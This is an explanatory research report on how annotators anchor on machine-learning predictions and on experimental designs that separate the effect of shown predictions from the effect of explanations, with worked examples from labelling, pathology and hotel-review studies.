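# Anchoring on Model Predictions, and How to Separate the Effect of Predictions from the Effect of Explanations

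## What anchoring on a model's prediction means

People who label data, check facts or make decisions often see a machine-learning model's answer while they work, and their answers tend to move towards it. For example, an annotator might have to mark a chatbot's sentence as accurate or inaccurate. Next to the sentence she sees a second model's label, "accurate", and a short rationale that quotes two web pages. She reads all of it and marks the sentence accurate.

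The dataset entry is the same whatever made her agree. She may have already known the fact, in which case she would have given the same answer with nothing else on the screen. She may have adopted the model's label. Or the rationale may have persuaded her, and would have done so even with the label hidden.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) ran experiments of nearly this form at Google DeepMind. Raters judged sentences from the company's Gemini model, some with the output of a fact-checking model in view and some without. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checking model was least confident, raters who saw none of its output were right 71.3% of the time when its label was right and 61.5% of the time when its label was wrong. The scoring allowed only two labels, so these raters agreed with 71.3% of the correct labels and up to 38.5% of the wrong ones without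 seeing them. Measuring influence by how often people agree with a label on the screen would wrongly include this agreement.

In this report, an annotator is anyone who assigns labels, scores or verdicts to cases, such as a crowd worker or a pathologist. A prediction is the answer, label or score that a model gives for a case, as shown to the annotator, even if it isn't about the future. An explanation is anything shown as grounds for the prediction, such as highlighted words, a heatmap over an image, similar cases, quoted evidence or a written rationale, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. Predictions and explanations can be hard to separate in practice. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si and colleagues (2023) gave some fact-checkers explanations from ChatGPT that included the model's true-or-false verdict, so the fact-checkers could not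 read the explanation without also seeing the verdict.

### The classic experiments and their explanations

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, demonstrated anchoring by asking people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. They first spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant to get a number between 0 and 100. The participant said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then estimated it. The median estimate was 25% in the group whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45% in the group whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

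In Tversky and Kahneman's insufficient adjustment account, people start from the anchor, adjust away from it, and stop too soon. Strack and Mussweiler (1997) pointed out that this account applies only when the anchor is outside the range of answers the person finds acceptable, since otherwise the person has no reason to start adjusting. In their alternative, selective accessibility, considering the anchor as a possible answer brings to mind information that fits it, and the person then draws on that information when making the estimate. Strack, Bahnik and Mussweiler (2016), in *Anchoring*, defend this view by comparing anchoring with other effects of easily accessible knowledge.

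The effect is much better established than either explanation of it. If people stop adjusting too soon, then giving them less time should leave them closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, looked for this in four preregistered studies with 898 participants and did not find it. The first study is a weak test because participants with a time limit did not report feeling more time pressure than the others, although they answered about twice as fast. Röseler and colleagues also consider selective accessibility falsified, based on other groups' work.

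It is unclear how much of this applies to a model's label. There is no halfway point between "accurate" and "inaccurate", so an annotator who gives only a label can't adjust her answer gradually. In the one study where Röseler and colleagues made participants choose between two options, the anchoring effect disappeared. Selective accessibility applies more easily, because an annotator who has seen "accurate" can still think of reasons why the sentence might be accurate. A rationale would then give her more reasons of the same kind, so the effects of prediction and explanation would overlap rather than simply add up, though this is a conjecture based on a disputed account.

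Time to decide also seems to matter more with model predictions than with arbitrary numbers. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found in *Deciding Fast and Slow* that people agreed less with wrong AI predictions when they had longer to decide. This might mean that deferring to a model and being pulled by a random number are different processes, though both are called anchoring.

### When moving towards the model is an error

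A number from a wheel carries no information about the United Nations, so any difference between the two groups' estimates is a mistake. A model's prediction usually does carry information. Across all 1,918 sentences in the Gemini experiments, the fact-checking model was right 87.7% of the time and the average unassisted rater 75.1%, so a rater who moved towards the model's labels would mostly have moved towards the truth. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, the model was right only 60.5% of the time, less often than the raters, so moving towards its labels would have made them less accurate.

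So anchoring, for present purposes, is the pull of a value seen beforehand on a later judgement, beyond what the value's evidential worth justifies. Rastogi and colleagues give this a mathematical form. They start from an ideal reasoner who combines evidence by Bayes' rule, and attach an exponent to each ingredient. For a sentence that is either accurate or inaccurate, the person's final odds that it is accurate are

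final odds = (odds from the person's own reading)^α × (odds from the model's output)^β × (prior odds)^γ

The ideal reasoner has all three exponents equal to 1. Anchoring on the model means β is greater than 1. Confirmation bias, in this scheme, means γ is greater than 1, so the person gives too much weight to their initial belief.

Suppose, for example, that a model labels a sentence "accurate", and that it is right 80% of the time on accurate and inaccurate sentences alike. That label is four times as likely for an accurate sentence as for an inaccurate one, which gives odds of 4 to 1. The annotator initially considers both answers equally likely, and her own reading favours "inaccurate" by 2 to 1. With β = 1, her final odds are 4 to 2 in favour of "accurate". She should change her mind, and doing so is a good use of advice even if the sentence later turns out to be false. Now suppose her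 reading had favoured "inaccurate" by 6 to 1. With β = 1, the final odds are 4 to 6, so she should keep her own answer. With β = 2, they are 16 to 6 and she switches to the model's answer, which is the only case of anchoring among the three.

The annotator with β = 2 behaves exactly like one who wrongly believes that the model is right 94% of the time (odds of 16 to 1) and weights that belief correctly. Both move further than the model's real accuracy justifies, so both are anchoring under the definition above, but telling them the model's true accuracy should help the second and may not help the first. The formula also combines the person's reading and the model's output as independent evidence, which overstates the prediction's value if both tend to be wrong on the same sentences. The most relevant limitation here is that Rastogi and colleagues define the model's output so that it can include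 an explanation as well as a prediction. A single β covers both, so estimating it would not separate their effects.

Researchers do not always use the stricter meaning. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, after at least two weeks, with an AI system's estimate in view. In their final estimates, the experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own earlier one. Rosbach and colleagues take this as confirmation of anchoring bias, but they also note that a weight of about one half is generally rational for independent, well-intentioned advice. Their result shows that the AI's estimate influenced the experts, but judging whether it influenced them too much would require a benchmark for the appropriate weight.

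### Automation bias, over-reliance and under-reliance

Automation bias is a related idea from aviation research. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes it in terms of two kinds of error. People make omission errors when they miss a problem because an automated aid didn't flag it, and commission errors when they follow an aid's directive without checking it or despite other evidence against it.

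In her first experiment, 80 students worked through simulated flight tasks, half of them with an aid that announced events on the instruments. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always correct. On six events the aid failed to make an announcement, and students who had it missed 2.44 of the six on average, against 0.18 for students without it. On six others the aid gave a directive that conflicted with the instruments, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Despite this bias, the aid was useful overall, because students who had it gave more correct responses across all 100 events, 88.67 against 83.68.

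Anchoring and automation bias overlap, but they are different. People can anchor on a value from any source, even a wheel of fortune, whereas automation bias requires a machine as the source. Automation bias also includes omission errors, in which no value is displayed to anchor on. The two overlap in commission errors, which is presumably why Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring as a facet of automation bias. They measured automation bias itself by counting the cases in which an expert abandoned an initially correct estimate for wrong AI advice, and found a rate of about 7%. Legal usage is looser still. The European Commission's *Article 14* page on the European Union's AI Act describes automation bias as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, which does not separate the cause from the result.

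Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both terms describe an outcome without identifying its cause. The annotator whose own reading leaned 2 to 1 against the model was right to switch, but in the fraction of such cases where the model is wrong, she will still be counted as over-relying. Conversely, an annotator whose β is far too high gives correct answers whenever the model does, so the problem can't be detected from those cases.

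Raters would also have agreed with the model some of the time without seeing its prediction. Jain and colleagues account for this in measuring over-reliance by comparing assisted and unassisted raters on the sentences the model got wrong. They report over-reliance only if assistance made raters worse. For under-reliance, they count every wrong answer on sentences the model got right, without making this comparison. The two figures are therefore not on the same scale, and comparing them doesn't show which problem is bigger.

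### Judging the truth and predicting the model

So far the annotator's job has been to say what is true. Many studies of explanations instead use a simulation task, in which people predict what the model will output, whether or not it is true. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) state the difference formally. Let f(x) be the true label of a case x and g(x) the label the model gives it. Judging the truth means estimating f(x), and simulation means estimating g(x). A third task, spotting the model's errors, means judging whether f(x) and g(x) differ. If there are only two possible labels and the model's label is visible, the first and third tasks are equivalent, because anyone who knows the model's label and whether it is wrong also knows the true label.

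*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used the same 24 photographs of food for a simulation task and a truth task, with a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. In the simulation task, participants saw the true fat content and an explanation, then predicted what the AI would decide. In the truth task, other participants decided for themselves whether the fat content was above a threshold, with either no AI, only its recommendation, or its recommendation and an explanation.

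The explanations either showed four similar plates or listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In the simulation task, participants correctly predicted 64% of the AI's decisions with either style. In the truth task, when the AI was wrong, participants were correct 63% of the time with similar plates and 48% with lists of ingredients. Someone choosing a style by simulation scores alone would have missed this difference.

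The two tasks need different controls because the prediction plays a different part in each. When people judge the truth, the prediction is advice. The experimenter has to know the true labels and keep them from the participants, include enough cases where the model is wrong, and run a blind condition, in which people judge the cases without any of the model's output. In the task of predicting the model, moving towards the prediction is success because it is the correct answer, and showing it would reduce the task to copying. The experimenter therefore has to check whether the explanation gives the answer away, and compare the participants with people who try to predict the model without an explanation.

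Buçinca and colleagues had no such group in their simulation task. A participant who ignored the explanations and always guessed that the AI would answer correctly would have scored 75%, more than the 64% that participants scored. People can often predict a reasonably accurate model by working out the right answer themselves, so a simulation score means little unless we know what they would score by doing only that.

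### Why it matters for training and evaluating models

Human labels are used both to train models and to grade them. Jain and colleagues note that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, depends on those judgements being accurate. Anchoring can make labels less accurate while making them look better. For example, suppose a model labels 80% of sentences correctly and annotators who can't see its labels get 90% right, with unrelated errors. The two agree on 74% of sentences. If the annotators see the model's labels first and adopt them in half of the disagreements, the accuracy of the human labels falls to 85%, but the model's score against those labels rises to 87%. Some annotation projects already guard against this, including *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which revealed model outputs only after annotators had made their first judgements.

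The same concern applies to people whose job is to catch a model's mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the model's suggestions were correct and 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, where they were wrong. This suggests that people mostly adopted good answers without becoming much better at overriding bad ones. Because every participant in that condition saw the answers and explanations together, the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

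## Testing whether shown predictions change people's labels

To find out whether a model's predictions change people's labels, researchers have to know which labels people would have given without them. The basic experiment compares a blind condition with a prediction-only condition, in which annotators see the model's label but no reasons for it. It goes as follows:

1. Run the model once on every case and store its labels, including those that annotators will not see.
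2. Assign annotators to the two conditions at random, or draw at random which cases each annotator judges blind, so that every case gets labels in both conditions.
3. Compare how often people's labels match the stored ones in each condition.
4. Compare how often people use each label in each condition.
5. For cases with a known correct answer, compare accuracy, separately for cases the model got right and cases it got wrong.

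The rate at which annotators agree with the labels they see isn't enough to determine whether those labels influenced them. Suppose annotators who see the model's labels agree with 85% of them. If annotators in the blind condition agree with 82% of the same labels, showing the labels probably made little difference. If they agree with only 50%, showing the labels changed at least 35% of the answers.

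In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), two annotators reviewed a language model's emotion labels for 40 Polish texts and agreed with 70% to 80% of them. When the researchers hid the labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer. Two annotators and 40 texts are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but the researchers showed the labels again for the remaining 160 texts.

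The two conditions also have to cover the same cases. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human assessors' labels with GPT-4o's on whether a cited passage supports a sentence. The labels matched exactly 56% of the time when the assessors worked from scratch and 72% when they saw GPT-4o's label. But the first figure comes from 22 search topics and the second from 14 others, so easier topics may explain some of the difference.

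A study needs fewer people if each annotator judges some cases blind and others with the model's label, because each person serves as their own comparison. But the model's influence may carry over to the cases they judge blind. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had participants classify images of fictitious tissue samples, either with help from a biased AI or without help. Those with the AI made more errors, even after a warning that AI can be wrong. In an earlier study, Vicente and Matute found that people kept repeating the AI's errors after its help had ended. Blind answers collected after assisted ones may therefore already be biased towards the model's predictions, which would make its influence look smaller than it is. Using different people for the two conditions avoids this.

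### Altering the displayed label at random

A blind comparison shows what happens when people see the model's actual labels, but the model tends to be wrong on difficult or misleading sentences, which people may well get wrong unaided. The model rarely mislabels easy sentences, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a wrong label could mislead people on them.

Researchers can break this link by changing the displayed label on a random selection of cases. Some annotators then see "accurate" next to a sentence and others see "inaccurate" next to the same sentence. The pull of the label is

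share answering "accurate" when shown "accurate" − share answering "accurate" when shown "inaccurate"

Suppose 80% of annotators answer "accurate" when shown the predicted label "accurate", and 45% do when shown "inaccurate". Both groups judge the same sentence, so its content can't explain the 35-point difference. If 60% of annotators who see no prediction answer "accurate", then showing "accurate" adds 20 points and showing "inaccurate" subtracts 15.

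Reversing some of the model's predictions makes the displayed labels less accurate. If a model is right 90% of the time on two-way labels and the researchers reverse 20% of them, the displayed labels are right only 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). Annotators who notice the extra errors may trust the displayed labels less than they would have trusted the model's real predictions. The researchers also have to tell annotators about the changes afterwards and keep the affected labels out of the dataset.

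A large shift toward the displayed label is not necessarily anchoring in the strict sense, because annotators with good reason to trust the model should give weight to that label even when researchers have secretly reversed it. Telling annotators how often the displayed labels are right would let researchers judge whether the shift is too large.

Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*, used this kind of manipulation with a score instead of a label. They asked 214 university teachers to grade the same student paper, with a fictitious report that put its AI-generated content at either 7% or 87%. Teachers who saw 87% gave the paper lower marks overall and lower ratings for originality, language and logical structure. The paper was the same, so the report must have caused the difference. But every teacher saw a report, so it's unclear whether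 the high score lowered the marks, the low score raised them, or both. The study used only one paper, so the size of the effect may also be specific to that text.

### Crowdworkers who saw GPT-4's labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran a preregistered experiment with a blind condition, 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. Most of it used 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about health and Covid vaccination. Workers chose which of 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" or "Family & Friends", applied to each quote. Each worker took part in only one condition. Five workers judged each quote in each condition, and a label counted if at least three of the five chose it.

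The blind group saw only the quotes. The other three groups also saw the labels GPT-4 had chosen, without any reasons. One group saw them as a line of "suggested tags" below the quote, and another saw the same line with a note that the tags came from AI. The last group saw the labels already highlighted in the form.

The majority vote included 40% of GPT-4's suggested labels in the blind condition and between 81% and 87% in the three assisted conditions. Unanimous choices of GPT-4's labels also rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and were most common for the highlighted answers. Workers found the suggestions about equally helpful whether or not they were told that the suggestions came from AI. The result was somewhat weaker in a repetition with suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, where the majority confirmed 65% of the suggested labels.

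This changed which motivations appeared common in the conversations. In the blind condition, the label for people who based their vaccination decision on data applied to 4 of the 200 quotes, the fewest of any personal motivation. When workers saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, it applied to 19 and tied for second most common. Someone using these labels to plan a vaccination campaign could draw quite different conclusions from the two conditions.

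Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on each quote in the blind condition and 66 to 79 seconds in the three conditions with GPT-4's suggested labels. Assisted workers also had to rate the suggestions, which may account for the extra time, so the experiment doesn't show that suggestions slow people down. Assisted workers reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task, but they did no better on the questions that checked basic understanding.

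It is harder to tell whether the labels got worse, because the categories are open to interpretation and there was no independent set of correct answers. A worker choosing from 20 labels can easily overlook one that fits, and a suggestion might remind them of it. So the experiment shows that the suggestions strongly influenced the labels, but not how much of this was anchoring and how much was useful help.

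### Scoring a model on labels it influenced

Evaluating a model against its own labels after people have corrected them is partly circular. A common measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are right) with recall (the share of the right labels that the model finds). For a single label, F1 is twice the number of cases where both the model and the annotators apply the label, divided by the number where the model applies it plus the number where the annotators do.

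For example, suppose annotators who can't see any model's predictions find a theme in 10 of 100 quotes. Model A labels 20 quotes with the theme, including 5 of those 10, so its F1 is 2 × 5 / (20 + 10) = 0.33. Model B labels 10 quotes, including 6 of the annotators' 10, so its F1 is 2 × 6 / (10 + 10) = 0.60. The annotators then label the quotes again, this time seeing model A's predictions. They keep their original 10 and add 12 of the 15 other quotes that A labeled. Model B labeled none of those 12.

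| | Blind labels | Labels made with A's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes with the theme | 10 | 22 |
| F1 of model A | 0.33 | 0.81 |
| F1 of model B | 0.60 | 0.38 |

Neither model has changed, but A's score has more than doubled and A now looks better than B. The blind labels aren't necessarily correct, since the annotators may have missed the theme in some of the 12 quotes. But A's new score can't show whether they did, because A is now scored partly against its own answers.

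Schroeder and colleagues found inflation of about this size. GPT-4's F1 averaged 0.47 across the 20 labels when scored against the blind workers' labels, and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions as text. The largest increase was from 0.20 to 0.76, for a label about health education by community organisations. The score for discussion of life after the pandemic was 0.81 both times. Llama's average rose in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.79. The lower averages may not be the models' true scores, because the blind workers often disagreed and this noise would lower any model's score.

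An older experiment shows that anchoring can change which system looks best. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) tested two parsers, programs that mark the grammatical relations between the words of a sentence, on 360 sentences by learners of English. The parsers were about equally accurate, analysing 82.3% and 82.1% of words correctly, when scored against annotations that one person had made from scratch and another had reviewed. Other trained annotators then corrected each parser's output without knowing where it came from. The first parser scored 89.2% and the second 84.9% when scored against the first parser's corrected output. The first scored 84.4% and the second 87.9% when scored against the second parser's corrected output.

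Each parser scored best on the standard made from its own output, but its score also rose on the standard made from the other's. That second increase probably occurred because the parsers made some of the same choices and the annotators left them in place. Evaluating a different model from the one that supplied the suggestions therefore only partly solves the problem. It may not help much with language models, since Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4's labels resembled Llama's more closely than they resembled the blind workers'.

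Berzak and colleagues also checked quality by having an annotator who had not worked on the sentence rank the competing analyses without knowing their source. These annotators preferred the analysis made without a parser in 57% to 64% of disagreements. Mikulová, Straka and colleagues (2023), in *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation*, found that on the same kind of task, starting from the output of a high-accuracy parser made annotators faster and more consistent without reducing quality. One possible reason for this more favourable result is that the parsers in the earlier experiment were trained on web text but used on essays with grammatical errors. The higher consistency is weak evidence of quality, though, because annotators who start from the same suggestions will tend to agree even where the suggestions are wrong.

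### Expert annotators

Experts also move towards a model's suggestions, though crowdworkers may be unusually willing to accept them. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to assign topics to the paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one interview blind and another with GPT-4's topics in view, and each of the four interviews appeared once in each condition. Average agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 43.9% blind and 71.5% with suggestions. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so these figures are not the percentage of matching labels.

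The change in agreement varied widely between experts. One expert's agreement rose from 29.0% to 84.4%, while another's rose only from 59.6% to 62.2%. Some of this variation may come from the interviews themselves, since each expert labelled different ones in the two conditions. Choi and colleagues report a tiny p-value for the overall difference, but their test treats about 176 paragraphs in each condition as independent observations, even though only four people labelled them.

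The model also had some influence on the blind condition. The experts had drawn up the list of 20 topics together in an earlier stage, in which two of them worked with topics suggested by GPT-4. Eight topics on the final list matched GPT-4's exactly. The two experts who worked without suggestions had produced a combined list of 27 topics, while the two with suggestions had produced 12. So a model can influence the categories before anyone labels a case, and a blind condition that uses those categories will not reveal this influence.

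Unlike the crowdworkers, these experts worked much faster with suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96. These figures exclude one expert who was delayed by interruptions. Checking topics already marked on an hour-long interview may save more effort than checking a few tags on a short quote, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

The harm from wrong suggestions is easier to see in medicine, where a case often has a known answer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* is closer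 to the basic test, because nine readers examined the same 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the marks and 23% with them. Very experienced readers gave that rating 63% of the time in both conditions, but this result is based on only 30 readings.

### When people reject suggestions

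In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied what makes people correct a suggestion. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted errors in some. Each worker checked ten tables. The results come from the last seven, four of which had a wrong figure. Accepting a wrong figure counted as undercorrection, and rejecting a right one counted as overcorrection.

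Half of the workers had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They made fewer corrections than the others, presumably because accepting a figure was less work. This led to more undercorrection but less overcorrection, so accuracy hardly changed. Whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong made no difference, which is surprising if people decide early how far to trust a system. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of workers had no clear effect either, though it may have been too small or seemed out of reach.

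Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among workers who had answered a survey a week earlier, those with a more favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate. Sceptical workers rejected more figures, including right ones. Since four of the seven figures were wrong, rejecting all of them would have scored 57% and accepting all of them 43%. Some of the sceptics' advantage may therefore come from the high error rate, and rejecting more figures could reduce accuracy with a model that is usually right.

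The experiment had no blind condition, so the undercorrection can't all be attributed to the suggestion. Workers caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes but only 31% of those that required applying the reporting rules. Some workers probably deferred to the AI on the harder errors. Others may have misunderstood the rules and would have chosen the same wrong figure from the table without the suggestion.

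The most reassuring evidence comes from *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021). Twenty-one students, randomly divided into three groups, labelled tweets as unrelated to the government's Covid measures, neutral, supportive or opposed. One group saw no suggestions, another saw labels suggested by a fixed model, and the third saw suggestions from a model that also learned from each student's answers. Students who saw suggestions accepted about 70% of them, and this share did not grow between the first and second rounds. Students in the fixed-model group changed 99 suggested labels from neutral to unrelated and 101 from supportive to neutral or unrelated. The researchers concluded that the students could still think critically about the suggestions.

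The students did not accept every suggestion, but the suggestions could still have influenced them considerably. The fixed model had been right on 68% of expert-labelled tweets held back from its training, so an acceptance rate of about 70% is consistent with both careful students and students who missed some errors and rejected some good labels. Knowing how often the blind group agreed with the same suggestions would settle how much influence they had, but Beck, Lee and colleagues do not report this.

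Their label counts do suggest some influence. The blind group called 40.1% of tweets unrelated and 34.6% neutral, while the group with the fixed model called 32.7% unrelated and 41.5% neutral. The shift matches the model's most common error, which was to call unrelated tweets neutral. But each group had only seven students, so the shift could also reflect differences between the students.

Accuracy on 60 tweets with expert labels was 71% in the blind group and 91% in the group with the fixed model. The suggestions were right on 97% of these tweets, so following them was a good strategy. Good suggestions can therefore help untrained annotators a great deal, but we can infer little from this result about how the students would deal with bad ones.

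### Fewer "I don't know" answers

Measuring only agreement and accuracy can miss a change in whether people answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, who were asked six questions about visual details in films and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that the AI system they used almost always got wrong. In some conditions, participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money by declining. The table gives the share of questions that participants declined to answer.

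| Experiment | AI answer appears | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | On request | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | On request | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | On request | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | On request | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | On request | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | Automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% |

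The fourth experiment is closest to ordinary labelling with suggestions, because participants saw the AI's answer whether they wanted it or not. Stakes somewhat raised the share of declined questions in the third and fourth experiments, but the share stayed far below the level without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues expected stakes to matter less when AI was available, but did not find this.

Without money at stake, participants answered 27.5% of questions correctly on their own and 9.2% with AI, so the AI must have replaced some correct answers as well as some admissions of ignorance. The second experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without stakes, participants averaged 30 on their own and 76 with AI. Stakes made people more careful, and in the fourth experiment correct answers with AI rose from 7% to 14% when money was involved. Participants without AI still did better,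 at 27%.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the change can't be sensible reliance on a good tool, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But the participants couldn't have known this in advance, and someone who expects an AI to be right about films has a reason to answer where they would otherwise decline. The experiments show a strong effect on people's willingness to answer. They don't establish whether this effect exceeds what people's beliefs about the AI justified, or whether it would be as large if the AI were usually right.

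A labelling study can detect this effect only if annotators have a "can't tell" option both with and without the model's prediction. If the form requires a label, unsure annotators will guess when the prediction is hidden and may adopt the model's label when it is shown. Agreement with the model will then be higher when predictions are shown, but researchers won't be able to identify from the labels which annotators agreed without knowing the answer.

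## Defining the separate effects of predictions and explanations

Experiments that compare a blind condition with a prediction-only condition measure what a bare label does to people's answers. Many labelling tools also display reasons for the label. To separate the two influences, researchers can vary them independently, so that some annotators see only the prediction, some only the explanation, some both and some neither. This two-by-two design has four conditions:

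| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | Blind: Y(0,0) | Explanation-only: Y(0,1) |
| Prediction | Prediction-only: Y(1,0) | Combined: Y(1,1) |

Y(p,e) is the mean outcome in a condition. The first number is 1 if annotators see the prediction and 0 if they don't, and the second number works the same way for the explanation. The outcome can be accuracy, agreement with the model's stored label, time per case or anything else that researchers can measure in all four conditions. If they assign annotators at random, the average in each group estimates the corresponding Y. The separate effects are differences between these means:

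| Effect | Formula |
|---|---|
| Prediction alone | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) |
| Explanation alone | Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) |
| Explanation given the prediction | Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) |
| Prediction given the explanation | Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) |
| Interaction | [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)] − [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)] |

The interaction is the effect of an explanation when annotators also see the prediction, minus its effect when they don't. If the effects of predictions and explanations overlap, as the selective accessibility account of anchoring suggests, an explanation will add less when annotators also see the prediction, and the interaction will be negative.

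"The effect of the explanation" is ambiguous unless we specify what else annotators see. Kahan, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands for factorial trials*, make this point about medical trials that test two treatments at once. They define the effect of one treatment separately for patients who don't receive the other treatment and for patients who do. The two effects are equal only if the treatments don't interact. They also define the effect for patients who receive the other treatment as they would in usual practice. A labelling tool that lets annotators open a rationale would be similar, and the effect of its predictions could depend on how many annotators open the rationale.

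### What common study designs can identify

A comparison identifies an effect if it would give the right value with enough participants. Many studies include only two or three of the four conditions, which limits the effects they can identify.

| Conditions in the study | What the study identifies |
|---|---|
| Blind and prediction-only | Prediction alone |
| Blind and explanation-only | Explanation alone |
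| Prediction-only and combined | Explanation given the prediction |
| Explanation-only and combined | Prediction given the explanation |
| Blind and combined | Only the total |
| Blind, prediction-only and combined | Prediction alone, and explanation given the prediction |
| All four | All five effects |

Comparing "both" with "nothing" identifies none of the separate effects, because the total is the sum of three unknown numbers:

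Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = prediction alone + explanation alone + interaction

If accuracy rises from 50% in the blind condition to 70% in the combined one, the prediction may account for all 20 points while people ignore the explanation, or the explanation may account for all 20. Each might also add 15 points by itself, with an interaction of −10. More participants would make the 20-point estimate more precise but wouldn't help researchers choose between these possibilities. Xu and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5-mini has this problem.

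The three-condition design in the table is common. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), for instance, compared people who saw no AI output, an AI prediction, or a prediction with an explanation. This design can show whether explanations improve a tool that already displays predictions. But it can't show whether the explanation would have worked as well without the prediction.

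A two-by-two study may not have the four conditions needed here. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), participants chose a pension portfolio, saw a recommendation from a GPT model, and could then revise their choice. The experiment varied which version of GPT made the recommendation and whether a written rationale came with it. Everyone received a recommendation, so the experiment identifies the effect of adding a rationale to a recommendation, but not the effect of a rationale alone.

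*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) has a more complete design, with 290 participants who judged whether a theme was present in a text. In four of its five conditions, participants received no assistance, a recommendation, a way to explore the evidence for different interpretations, or both the recommendation and the exploration. These four form a two-by-two design if the exploration works the same way with and without the recommendation. The fifth condition combines a recommendation with a more conventional explanation. No condition provides that explanation without a recommendation, so the study can't measure the explanation's effect on its own.

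### A worked example with hotel reviews

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, ran an early study with all four conditions. Crowdworkers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and other crowdworkers had written the deceptive ones for an earlier project. The model, a simple classifier that gives each word a weight, was right on 87% of the 320 test reviews.

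Each condition had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for every correct answer. No one took part in more than one condition. One explanation was a heatmap that shaded the ten most heavily weighted words in a review, with darker shades for larger weights. The shading was always blue, whether a word pointed towards "genuine" or "deceptive", to avoid revealing the prediction. Another explanation showed two similar reviews from the training data, one genuine and one deceptive, with their correct labels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

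| | No explanation | Heatmap | Similar reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predicted label | 51.1 | 57.6 | 54.4 |
| Predicted label | 61.9 | 72.5 | 69.7 |

For the heatmap, the effects on accuracy are:

- **Prediction alone:** 61.9 − 51.1 = 10.8 points
- **Explanation alone:** 57.6 − 51.1 = 6.5 points
- **Explanation given the prediction:** 72.5 − 61.9 = 10.6 points
- **Prediction given the explanation:** 72.5 − 57.6 = 14.9 points
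- **Interaction:** 10.6 − 6.5 = 4.1 points

The heatmap seems to have helped more when people also saw the label. The interaction for the similar reviews is nearly the same, at 4.5 points. But interaction estimates are imprecise. Even if all 1,600 judgements in each condition were independent, the standard error for the heatmap's interaction would be about 2.4 points, so the data are compatible with no interaction.

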